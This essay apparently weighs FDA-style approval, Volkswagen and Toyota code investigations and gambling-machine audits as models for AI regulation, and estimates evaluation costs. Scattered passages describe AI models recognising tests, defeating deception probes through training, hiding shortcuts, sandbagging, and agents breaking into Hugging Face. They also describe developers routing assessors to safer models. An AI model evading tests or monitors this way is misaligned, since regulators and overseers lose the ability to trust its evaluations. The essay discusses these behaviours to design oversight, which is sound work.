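Evidence about how a drug works affects how much testing the FDA demands. The agency traditionally expected two successful pivotal trials, although since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one trial with supporting evidence. That evidence can include the drug's mechanism or the results of similar drugs. In February 2026, Prasad, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, and Makary, then head of the agency, announced that one trial would be the new default.

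The statistical argument for a second trial is that useless drugs sometimes pass one by luck. At the usual threshold, a useless drug passes one trial 250 times in 10,000, but passes two only about 6 times in 10,000. How much this matters depends on how many useless drugs companies test. Suppose that 10% of the drugs in pivotal trials work and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. Of 1,000 drugs, about 90 working ones and 22 useless ones pass a single trial, so a fifth of the successes are useless. If good laboratory science raises the share of working drugs to half, less than 3% of the successes are useless. A second trial would reduce that share to below 1% even if only 10% of the drugs work.

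The case for a single trial therefore depends on the laboratory science behind the drug. Prasad and Makary accept that the FDA may ask for more trials if a drug's mechanism is unclear, or if its trial measured an indirect sign of benefit. Draft guidance from June 2026 also warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) reports that former senior FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the shift to single trials.

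Laboratory analysis can sometimes replace a trial of effectiveness. Biosimilars are near copies of complex biological medicines, and chemists can compare a copy with the original in great detail. *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), co-written by a developer of biological drugs, argues that a further trial may then add little. But the comparison is informative only because the original has already been through trials. The article insists on trials for a drug that targets a mechanism nobody has tested in people, such as a new one for Alzheimer's.

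The FDA has also proposed relying more on mechanism when a disease is so rare that a randomised trial is impossible. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) explains that the developer must identify a specific abnormality clearly connected to the disease and design a therapy that targets it directly. In their original description of this approach, Prasad and Makary also called for evidence that the therapy had reached its target and that patients had improved.

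### What FDA inspectors look at

The FDA inspects a medicine mostly to establish what it is and whether the company's evidence is genuine, not how it works. A chemist on the review team examines how the company made the drug, how stable it is and what impurities it contains. Manufacturers must test each batch for identity and strength before selling it, and FDA investigators visit factories to check equipment, batch records and laboratory data.

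In 2007 and 2008, American patients had severe reactions to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, and the FDA received reports of dozens of deaths. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had apparently replaced part of the drug with a cheaper chemical. The standard test measured how well a sample prevented clotting, and the substitute also prevented clotting, so contaminated batches passed. Chemists identified the substitute with methods that reveal molecular structure. The FDA had not inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the active ingredient because its staff had confused it with a plant with a similar name.

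In this case, examining the contents worked where a behavioural test had failed, but the chemists knew what pure heparin looks like. An AI inspector has no such reference for a safe model's weights.

Inspectors also check trial records against patients' own files. In 2002 they visited a doctor who had enrolled about 400 people in a study of the antibiotic telithromycin and found serious irregularities. She later went to prison for fraud. FDA statisticians usually receive data on individual patients, so they can repeat a company's analysis. An AI regulator could similarly ask for the transcripts behind a developer's test scores without needing the model's weights.

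### Why a model is harder to keep the same

Trial results from 3,000 patients apply to millions of later ones only if the factory keeps making the same substance. A company must get the FDA's approval before changing its manufacturing process in a way that could substantially affect the drug.

AI models meet part of this condition better than pills do. Every copy of a model's weights can be identical, and a regulator can confirm this by comparing a short code calculated from each copy. But developers replace the weights often. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June 2026, and by early October it had tested GPT-6.1 Astra. A phase 3 trial lasts one to four years, so one that began with GPT-5.6 in June would still have been running.

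A model's behaviour also depends on the developer's instructions, the tools it can use and the filters around it. A regulator would therefore have to approve the whole system rather than the weights alone, and decide which later changes needed new tests, much as the FDA does for changes at drug factories.

Pills also act differently in different people, and doctors often have to guess whether a trial's results apply to someone older or sicker than the volunteers. A pill can't detect that it is in a trial, but patients and doctors can, so researchers hide who received the placebo. Nobody has an equally dependable way to stop a model from recognising a test, so a model may behave differently after release even if its weights are identical.

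### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These people are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how 2,309 patients first tried up to three drugs. A drug suppressed the extra heartbeats of 1,727 of them, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to stay on that drug or take a placebo. Every patient in the main comparison had therefore already shown the internal improvement that doctors wanted.

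After an average of ten months, 7.7% of patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 3.0% of those on matching placebos. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports the final figures, which were slightly worse.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
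| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Without a placebo group, a doctor would have had trouble noticing the extra deaths, because people who have had heart attacks often die anyway. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so they would not have alerted doctors. The researchers could not explain the extra deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they continued testing the third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, but stopped that early too after an excess of cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

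Extra heartbeats could still be a good predictor of death despite the CAST results. They may be a sign of a damaged heart without causing death themselves, and a drug can remove the sign while doing harm in some other way.

A probe for deception could fail in the same way. Even if high readings predict deceptive behaviour, a developer that trains a model until the readings fall has not shown that the model deceives people less. Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, with a similar effect to the heart drugs. The model mentioned shortcuts less often but apparently took more of them. When an internal reading improves, a regulator should ask for a comparison of the model's behaviour before and after the change.

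### When an internal marker can stand in for an outcome

The FDA sometimes accepts evidence from an internal marker, called a surrogate endpoint, in place of evidence of a direct benefit such as longer life. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval. Blood pressure qualifies because many trials, with several types of drug, have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. A marker that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval for a serious disease, but the company generally has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. Under the June 2026 draft guidance, direct measures of benefit are preferred whenever they are feasible.

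Accelerated approval has had very different results for different drugs. The FDA approved imatinib, a leukaemia drug, in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Its mechanism was well understood, and Prasad and Makary point to the sharp fall in deaths that followed its adoption. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, even though its two large trials had produced conflicting results on whether it slowed their decline. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024 without finishing the trial meant to determine whether it did.

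To validate a probe as they validated blood pressure, researchers would need many models and several ways of changing them. They would have to show that when an intervention lowers the probe's reading, harmful behaviour falls by a predictable amount, even when a developer trains a model specifically to lower the reading. Until then, a regulator could treat a good reading like a promising early marker in medicine and allow a limited release with a deadline for better evidence. Even a limited release would be hard to justify if no one had compared the probe's readings with behaviour.

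### London's case for accuracy over explanation

In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, drew on medicine's experience with drugs to argue that a blanket preference for simpler models in medical AI is "simply a lethal prejudice", because less accurate diagnoses can kill patients. He was responding to critics who wanted hospitals to avoid systems that cannot explain their conclusions, even when these are more accurate than simpler ones.

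The philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine often establishes that a treatment works long before anyone knows why, and that plausible explanations have done great harm. For decades surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease from returning. Researchers expected beta-carotene to help prevent lung cancer, but in a trial, people at high risk who took large doses were more likely to develop it than those who did not. London wants regulators to approve an AI system only for specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, compare it with ordinary care, and keep checking it afterwards.

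A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia is an awkward case for this view. It was more accurate than rival systems, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to choose whom to send home could have killed people. London answers that the network was right about the risk under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on.

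Testing the network's predictions on past records would not have exposed the danger, because the patients in those records had received the extra care. A trial of the hospital's decisions could have exposed it, but only by putting patients at risk. Researchers noticed the pattern because they could read a simpler model trained on the same records. Inspection was useful here for raising suspicions, even though the accuracy figures were correct.

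Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, object that a system helps patients only if doctors use it well. Doctors may reject a system they can't interpret, or misunderstand its output, so the more accurate system could lead to worse care. This objection is serious, but the trials London prefers could settle it, since they would measure what happens to patients when doctors use the system. Explanations produced after the fact may not help doctors much anyway, because they often come from a second, simpler model that approximates the first.

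London's argument is strongest for systems that do one task with a measurable result, such as reading a scan. It is much less useful to a regulator assessing a general-purpose chatbot, or a harm too rare or too dangerous to study in a trial.

### How the FDA judges AI-enabled devices

The FDA's approach to medical AI is broadly the one London recommends. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial that enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics, it detected the damage in about 87% of those who had it and correctly cleared about 91% of those who did not. The FDA judged the device mainly on that accuracy, not on an explanation of what its neural networks had learned.

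By May 2024 the FDA had authorised more than 800 AI-enabled devices, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval rules might work for advanced AI. Most have much weaker evidence behind them than IDx-DR. Their manufacturers usually have to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and they often do so with stored scans or records instead of a new trial. The number of authorised devices is therefore a poor measure of how well the FDA's method works.

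Explanations do matter in one part of the law. Some software that advises doctors falls outside the FDA's device rules, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. If doctors can't review the basis for a system's advice, its developer may have to supply evidence that isn't required of a competitor with a more transparent system.

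Updates were a problem for the FDA because a significant change to a device normally requires a new application. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it plans to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, it might plan to retrain a scan reader on images from new hospitals and release the new version only if it still detects at least 90% of tumours in a set of scans not used in training. The advance approval doesn't cover updates that fail their tests or changes outside the plan.

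An AI regulator could use this method for routine changes, such as a new safety filter or a small amount of extra training. The approved plan would name the tests to repeat and the results that would block the update. The method would not work for a new frontier model, because the developer can't list in advance what the model will be able to do.

### Would an "FDA for AI" work?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said the White House was considering a process under which AI models would be released once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The industry and others in the White House resisted the idea (CSIS, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). The order that Trump signed in June instead sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers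 can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, revived the proposal in October. In a podcast interview reported by the Chinese outlet IT之家 in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said that convincing the FDA takes a lot of work and something like a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least a similar requirement. *Certified Safe* also argues that approval rules deserve serious consideration, but warns that governments need to prepare before applying them to frontier models.

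Some of the FDA's methods would work well for AI. The company has to prove its case, and the regulator can refuse permission while the evidence is poor. More people use the product as the evidence improves. For common harms, such as bad medical advice, a developer could give a new model to a random sample of users and compare their outcomes with those of people still using the old one. This would provide better evidence than most pre-release tests, without requiring access to the weights.

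Approval would protect much less reliably against rare disasters, which a trial the size of a phase 3 drug trial would probably miss. The regulator would have to rely on tests of dangerous abilities, which are closer to the FDA's laboratory and animal studies than to its human trials. Those studies are good at ruling out some dangerous drugs, but most of the drugs that pass them fail later.

A drug trial also mainly endangers people who have agreed to take part. A model can harm people who have never used it, even before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. The FDA's 30-day review before the first human trial is the better precedent for such harms. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to get permission before they first give a powerful new model access to the internet or let it work unsupervised on their own systems.

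## Cars and gambling machines: what reading the code added to testing

Unlike a pill, a car can contain software that changes how it behaves during a test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with such software in the United States, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A different kind of test exposed the problem, and researchers later read the software to establish how it worked. In a dispute over Toyotas that reportedly accelerated by themselves, no test gave a clear answer, and two teams that read related code reached different conclusions.

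### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

Before a car goes on sale in the United States, its manufacturer must show that it meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. Testers run the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. The pattern is public, so anyone can repeat the test, but manufacturers also know exactly what it involves.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired researchers at West Virginia University because it wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, according to a timeline by one of those researchers, Thiruvengadam (2019). The contract was worth about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

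Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and in the hills (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They did not name the models, which were two Volkswagens and a BMW.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
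| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the hills | Not tested |

Ordinary differences between the road and the laboratory could not easily explain these results. The researchers started their road trips with a warm engine, which should pollute less than the cold start in the laboratory test. The Jetta's emissions rose by up to 90% while it cleaned its soot filter, far too little to explain an excess of 15 times or more.

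A badly chosen road test could have missed the problem. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the emissions limit, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Repeating the laboratory test would not have helped, because the cars would have passed every time.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested repaired cars and found that their emissions were still too high. CARB and the EPA then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had used a "defeat device", which weakens emissions controls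 in normal driving. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* put the cars' emissions in normal use at up to 40 times the limit.

The regulators therefore learned the cause without working it out from the code. Their power to refuse approval was probably as important as the measurements, since Volkswagen had spent more than a year offering other explanations.

### What the software analysis added

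In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the engine software and confirmed that it recognised the official test and changed how the engine ran. They worked from copies of the software and from technical documents that had reached car enthusiasts. The documents carried the copyright notice of Bosch, which supplied the engine controllers. The researchers could not be certain that the documents were genuine, but saw no sign of tampering.

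Reading the code also helped to show who was responsible. Bosch wrote the controller's code, and carmakers adjusted it for each model by setting certain values. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had created the defeat devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat had switched them on in their own cars. Exhaust measurements could not have distinguished the supplier's role from the carmaker's.

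Reading the code also allowed a much wider search. The researchers wrote a program to detect the Volkswagen device and ran it on 926 versions of the software. It found potential defeat devices in 406 of them, covering eight years and more than a dozen models. Testing all those cars on the road would have taken much longer. But the program searched for a design the researchers already understood, so it could have missed a new one. They found a different device in the Fiat 500X by studying its software separately, after road tests had led European authorities to investigate the manufacturer.

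Contag and colleagues argue that such software is almost impossible to discover through black-box testing. That is true of the standard laboratory test, but the West Virginia team's road test was also black-box, and it revealed the problem. The case supports inspection more for explaining and tracing a known problem than for finding an unknown one.

Whether a car is illegal can also depend on why its emissions are high. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit, and average emissions were more than six times what the rules allowed, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Manufacturers claimed that the law let them reduce emissions controls in some conditions, for example to protect the engine. A regulator can't settle that dispute from an emissions figure without knowing what triggers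 the reduction and whether the engine needs it.

US rules already required manufacturers to list and justify every device of this kind, while European rules differed on how manufacturers obtained exemptions (ICCT, 2016). The US requirement did not prevent Volkswagen's fraud, because the company had not disclosed its device, but it allowed regulators to act against the concealment as well as the pollution.

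### How regulators changed their tests

On 25 September 2015, a week after making the case public, the EPA told manufacturers that it would screen cars for defeat devices. It could now test a car in any conditions a driver might reasonably meet, and did not tell manufacturers which it would use. CARB (2015) also announced enhanced tests for diesel cars.

Less than six weeks later, a test of a few cars led the two agencies to accuse Volkswagen of using another defeat device in certain 2014 to 2016 models with larger diesel engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen again responded by revealing a much larger problem, telling the agencies that the device was in all its US cars with 3.0-litre diesel engines, going back to 2009.

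The European Union had been preparing road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) compared results from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, using data mostly from members of the group drafting the new rules. Road tests became compulsory for new models in September 2017. They were more realistic than laboratory tests but also more lenient, because the EU initially allowed a car to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides to account for varying road conditions.

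Regulators did not start reading every car's full source code. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* page summarises its 2019 white paper, which sets out seven steps for finding suspicious software by testing vehicles, because outsiders have difficulty evaluating such complex code. Kirill Levchenko, who worked on the Contag study, wanted regulators to go further. In UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, he said of tests on rollers, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore."

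An AI regulator can also vary its tests and keep them secret, which would help with models that recognise tests. But it may not be able to get an explanation as the EPA did. People at Volkswagen knew what the software was for and could eventually admit it. A model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company having planned it, so the company might be unable to explain the behaviour even if the regulator threatened to refuse approval.

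### Toyota: two readings of related code

Between 2000 and 2010, the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. Toyota had recalled cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals could stick, but critics also suspected the electronics. In Camrys from 2002 onwards, the pedal sent signals to a computer that controlled the throttle, instead of pulling a cable. NHTSA asked NASA engineers to investigate.

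Ordinary driving tests were unlikely to show whether an electronic fault was making Toyotas accelerate by themselves. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) puts the rate of reported incidents at about one per 1.4 billion miles. Toyota had reported 35 million miles of testing, which would have had only about a 1 in 40 chance of producing an incident, even if an electronic fault had caused every one reported. NASA also examined six cars from drivers who had complained, but found none that repeatedly accelerated by itself.

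The NASA team used automated tools to analyse more than 280,000 lines of code from the 2005 Camry, built models of how the software worked and tested the electronics. They found no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration by itself. In one car, a tiny metal growth had caused a short circuit in the pedal. Such a short circuit could make a car respond jerkily, but a large unintended acceleration would have required a second, very specific fault.

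NASA warned that the lack of proof against the system "does not vindicate" it, because no reasonable amount of testing or analysis could show that such complex software had no errors. But the transport secretary, Ray LaHood, went well beyond the evidence when he announced, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." Koopman (2014), a software safety specialist who testified against Toyota, contrasts the two statements.

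In September 2007, a 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. When the case went to trial in 2013, the plaintiffs' main software expert was Michael Barr, whose team had spent about 18 months examining Toyota's code in a secure room. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, he told the jury that the software was defective and could cause unintended acceleration.

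Barr's explanation centred on one of the main computer's 24 tasks, which calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran many of the safety checks meant to catch a fault. If a memory error stopped this task, the throttle could stay open while those checks failed too. Tests on real Camrys confirmed that stopping the task could leave the driver unable to control the throttle. If the driver was already braking when the task stopped, one remaining safeguard acted only after they took their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in an emergency.

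The 24 tasks can each be running or stopped, which gives more than 16 million combinations, and the effects also depend on what the car is doing. Nobody could test every case. Reading the code let Barr's team choose the failures most likely to matter and then try them in a car.

Barr said he found things NASA missed because his team had more time and more of the code. The table is based on his slides and on NASA's software appendix, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*.

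| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the code | About four months | About 18 months |
| Code for a second chip that monitored the main computer | Not provided | Examined |
| Hardware that corrects memory errors | Believed the car had it | Found that the car did not |
| Greatest use of one critical area of memory | 41%, according to Toyota | 94% |
| Main question | Did the electronics cause the incidents that drivers reported? | Could the software fail, and did it probably cause this crash? |

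NASA's main report lists error correction among the car's protections, which is consistent with Barr's claim that the investigators had the wrong information. The investigators worked in offices that Toyota controlled, met its engineers every day and relied on them for many technical facts. Toyota was evidently responsive, since it flew in specialists from Japan to answer questions. But an inspector should check crucial statements independently, and someone could have checked whether a particular chip corrected memory errors.

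Barr had an incentive to find fault because lawyers suing Toyota had hired him. His 800-page report is also confidential, so outsiders can't fully check his work. He concluded that a software failure was more likely than not, but acknowledged that he could not say for certain which defect had caused the crash, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence.

The jury agreed and awarded $3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). Toyota settled before the jury could decide on further damages. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm critical of Toyota, reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer thought the jury was also influenced by skid marks from Bookout's car, which suggested she had been braking. In *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, an online discussion among safety specialists, one participant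 objected that the experts had shown plausible ways for the software to fail but had not linked them directly to the crash.

The two conclusions can be reconciled because NASA had not found proof of an electronic cause, while the jury had to decide only what had probably happened in one crash. A regulator should decide which of these questions it wants answered before it orders an inspection. If the inspectors find no defect, it should report "we found no defect" in those words and state what they could not examine.

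### Gambling machines: reading code before every approval

Regulators of gambling machines routinely read code. In Nevada, a manufacturer seeking approval for a new machine must submit its program, including the source code written specifically for gambling. The state's Gaming Control Board examines machines with the help of registered private laboratories. Many other places rely on GLI-11, a technical standard from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International. The standard combines a review of the code that produces random results with statistical tests of those results.

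Nevada requires a machine to return, in theory, at least 75% of the money that players bet. Its random selections must also pass a chi-squared test, which measures how far the results differ from what chance would predict. For each symbol, the tester calculates

(observed count − expected count)² / expected count

and adds up the answers. Suppose a reel has ten equally likely symbols and the tester spins it 10,000 times, so each symbol should appear about 1,000 times. If one appears 1,100 times, another 900 times and the rest exactly 1,000 times, the total is 10 + 10 = 20. The limit for ten symbols at 95% confidence is 16.9, so the machine fails. A sound machine would also fail about one such test in 20, so a single failure is a reason to test again.

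Code review can answer some questions much more precisely than play can. For example, a machine with three reels of 64 positions each would have 262,144 possible results. A reviewer who knows the prize for each result can calculate the average payout exactly. Someone who only played the machine would need about 785,000 spins for a 95% chance of seeing a jackpot tied to one particular result. If winnings typically varied by ten times the bet, that player would need about 3.8 million spins to estimate the payout to within one percentage point.

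Results can also look random and still be predictable. In the early 1990s, Ronald Harris, a computer engineer at the Gaming Control Board, used what he knew about a keno game's code to predict the winning numbers. Investigators caught him in 1995 after an accomplice won $100,000 in Atlantic City. He had also secretly altered slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a certain sequence. His case shows why a reviewer might want to see the code and why a regulator has to supervise its own inspectors.

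### Checking the version in use

Approving a gambling machine does little to protect players if its operator can install a different program afterwards. In 1989, Nevada regulators accused American Coin, a slot machine operator, of running video poker machines programmed to avoid some of the biggest payouts.

To detect such changes, a laboratory calculates a hash of the approved program, a short code that will almost certainly be different if anyone changes even one character. An inspector can then calculate the hash of the program in a casino's machine and check that it matches, without having to understand the program or repeat the original review. Before giving final approval, Nevada can also require a trial of up to 180 days in a casino, which may reveal faults that appear only in real use.

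This check would not have caught Volkswagen, because its cars were running the software the company intended them to run. Matching hashes show that the copy in use is the same as the approved version, but the findings about that version could still be wrong.

### Which of these conditions AI models lack

Code review works for gambling machines because the code that decides the result is small, its purpose is narrow and manufacturers need approval before they change it. Regulators can also state the required payout as a number. Engine software is already much harder to review, as the two Toyota investigations showed. An expensive car can contain 100 million lines of code in total, according to Contag and colleagues.

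A large AI model has none of these advantages. Nobody can read its weights as instructions, and a regulator can't list every acceptable answer to every question. Developers also change their models far more often than a casino changes an approved game. Hiring more code reviewers would not solve the first two problems.

Checking the version is more promising, because weights can be hashed too. But a casino inspector has the machine in front of them, while a chatbot usually runs on the developer's servers. The developer could show the regulator the approved weights and use others to answer the public. To detect this, the regulator would need access to those servers, or secure hardware that can prove which weights are running.

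A regulator with only black-box access could send the same prompts many times to the approved model and to the public service, then compare the answers with a chi-squared test. It would have to use the same instructions and settings for both. The test might reveal that the developer had substituted a cheaper model, but it would probably miss a change that affected only a few rare requests.

Some of the software around a model is ordinary, readable code that controls which model receives a request, which filters apply and what the developer records. A developer could cheat as Volkswagen did by writing code that recognises an assessor's account and sends its requests to a safer model. Inspectors could look for this by tracing what happens to each request, much as reviewers trace requirements through aircraft software. Reading that code would not reveal whether the model itself had learned to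 recognise assessors.

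## Costs and practical barriers

Reading the code around a model and testing the model itself both take skilled staff. A regulator with a few dozen employees can't do both thoroughly for every release, so it needs to know roughly what each costs. Published figures cover the computing costs of behavioural tests fairly well, but a regulator has to estimate most of the labour costs. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the cost of the extra work that white-box access involves.

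### The price of a behavioural evaluation

The best public cost figures come from tests of agents, in which a model works through a task in many steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks. This covered 21,730 runs, at an average of $1.84 each. One pass through a single benchmark cost from $7.80 to $2,829. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800.

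On one set of web-browsing tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to run completed 40%, while another that cost $171 completed 42%. Because a more expensive agent can do worse, a regulator that wants to know the most a model can do may have to pay to test it in several set-ups.

A regulator also has to repeat the tests. On one customer-service benchmark, agents' success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when they had to succeed eight times in a row. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, agents would pass only 1.7% of tasks all eight times, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. Running the leaderboard's whole programme eight times would cost about $320,000.

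Prices for current models are similar. *Video2World* (2026), an October study of agents that build simulated environments from videos, reports a cost of about $6 per task for GPT-6 Astra. This gives an idea of what a long task costs now, although the study was not a safety test. By the formula given earlier, a regulator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 run in 10,000. Those runs would cost about $55,000 at the leaderboard's average price and $180,000 at $6 each. The same chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 run in a million would cost $5.5 million to $18 million.

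Checking the results can cost more than producing them. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs the US government about $350,000 a year including overheads, or roughly $175 an hour. Spending five minutes checking each of the 30,000 runs would take 2,500 hours and cost about $440,000. At the same rate, the 240 person-hours auditors spent on the sandbagging game would cost $42,000.

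METR's standard test measures how long a task a model can complete, and involves about 1,000 runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repairs and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, so they might not have had time for even this well-rehearsed test. The June 2026 executive order envisages 30 days of government access, which would leave time for the test and some follow-up.

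METR's test has no simple price. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked for cost data, METR explained that it tries to find the best performance a model can achieve, regardless of cost.

| Item | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, run once | About $40,000 | Measured |
| The same programme, run eight times | About $320,000 | Estimate |
| 30,000 agent runs | $55,000 to $180,000 | Estimate from measured prices |
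| METR's standard test of one model | At least one to two weeks | METR's description of its practice |
| Labour for METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic | About $185,000 | Estimate at the US government rate |
| Labour for Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI | Up to $700,000 | Estimate, if all six people work full time |
| Extra cost of white-box work | Apparently unpublished | None |
| Cost to a developer of a week's delay | Apparently unpublished | None |

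### What white-box work adds, and who pays

White-box work adds to the cost of an assessment in several ways. The developer has to let assessors run analyses on the weights without being able to copy them, and the assessors need specialists who can interpret the results. Some tools, such as Shenoy and colleagues' self-reporting add-on, also have to be rebuilt for each new base model, whereas editing prompts cost Karvonen and colleagues only $1 or $2 per investigation.

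Anthropic and OpenAI could help supply the missing cost figures by having their embedded assessors separately record the hours and computing power used for each kind of access. Without these figures, a regulator can't tell whether the extra faults that inspection catches justify its cost and its false alarms.

The regulator pays for its own staff and often for computing. The developer has to prepare documents, answer questions and provide secure facilities, and it risks a leak or a delayed release. Test computing is a minor expense for a developer. The eight-run programme comes to about $36,000 per model, less than 0.1% of the $50 million to $100 million that the Hugging Face article gives as the cost of training a frontier model.

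The public pays for regulators through taxes, and may also have to wait longer for useful products. If the evidence is poor, faults that assessors miss also harm the public. Nobody has a good measure of the delay or the harm, though they are probably the largest burdens.

Some spending is duplicated. A developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, because few testers publish detailed results that others can reuse. Governments could publish theirs, but the main US government body that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has reportedly received orders to stop publishing its findings. Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about these reports in June 2026 (*CAISI Letter*). There may be security reasons for withholding some results, but other testers then have to pay to repeat the work.

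### Public budgets and scarce expertise

The United Kingdom has the best-funded of the public testing bodies described here. Its science and technology department, DSIT, allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute (AISI) for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million. AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

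CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year. Congress provided up to $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, and the rest came from a loan spread over two years. The full $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees at $350,000 each, with nothing left for computing. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million for a basic service and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. IFP is campaigning for a larger budget, but its higher figure is in line with what comparable bodies spend. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte has suggested close to $100 million.

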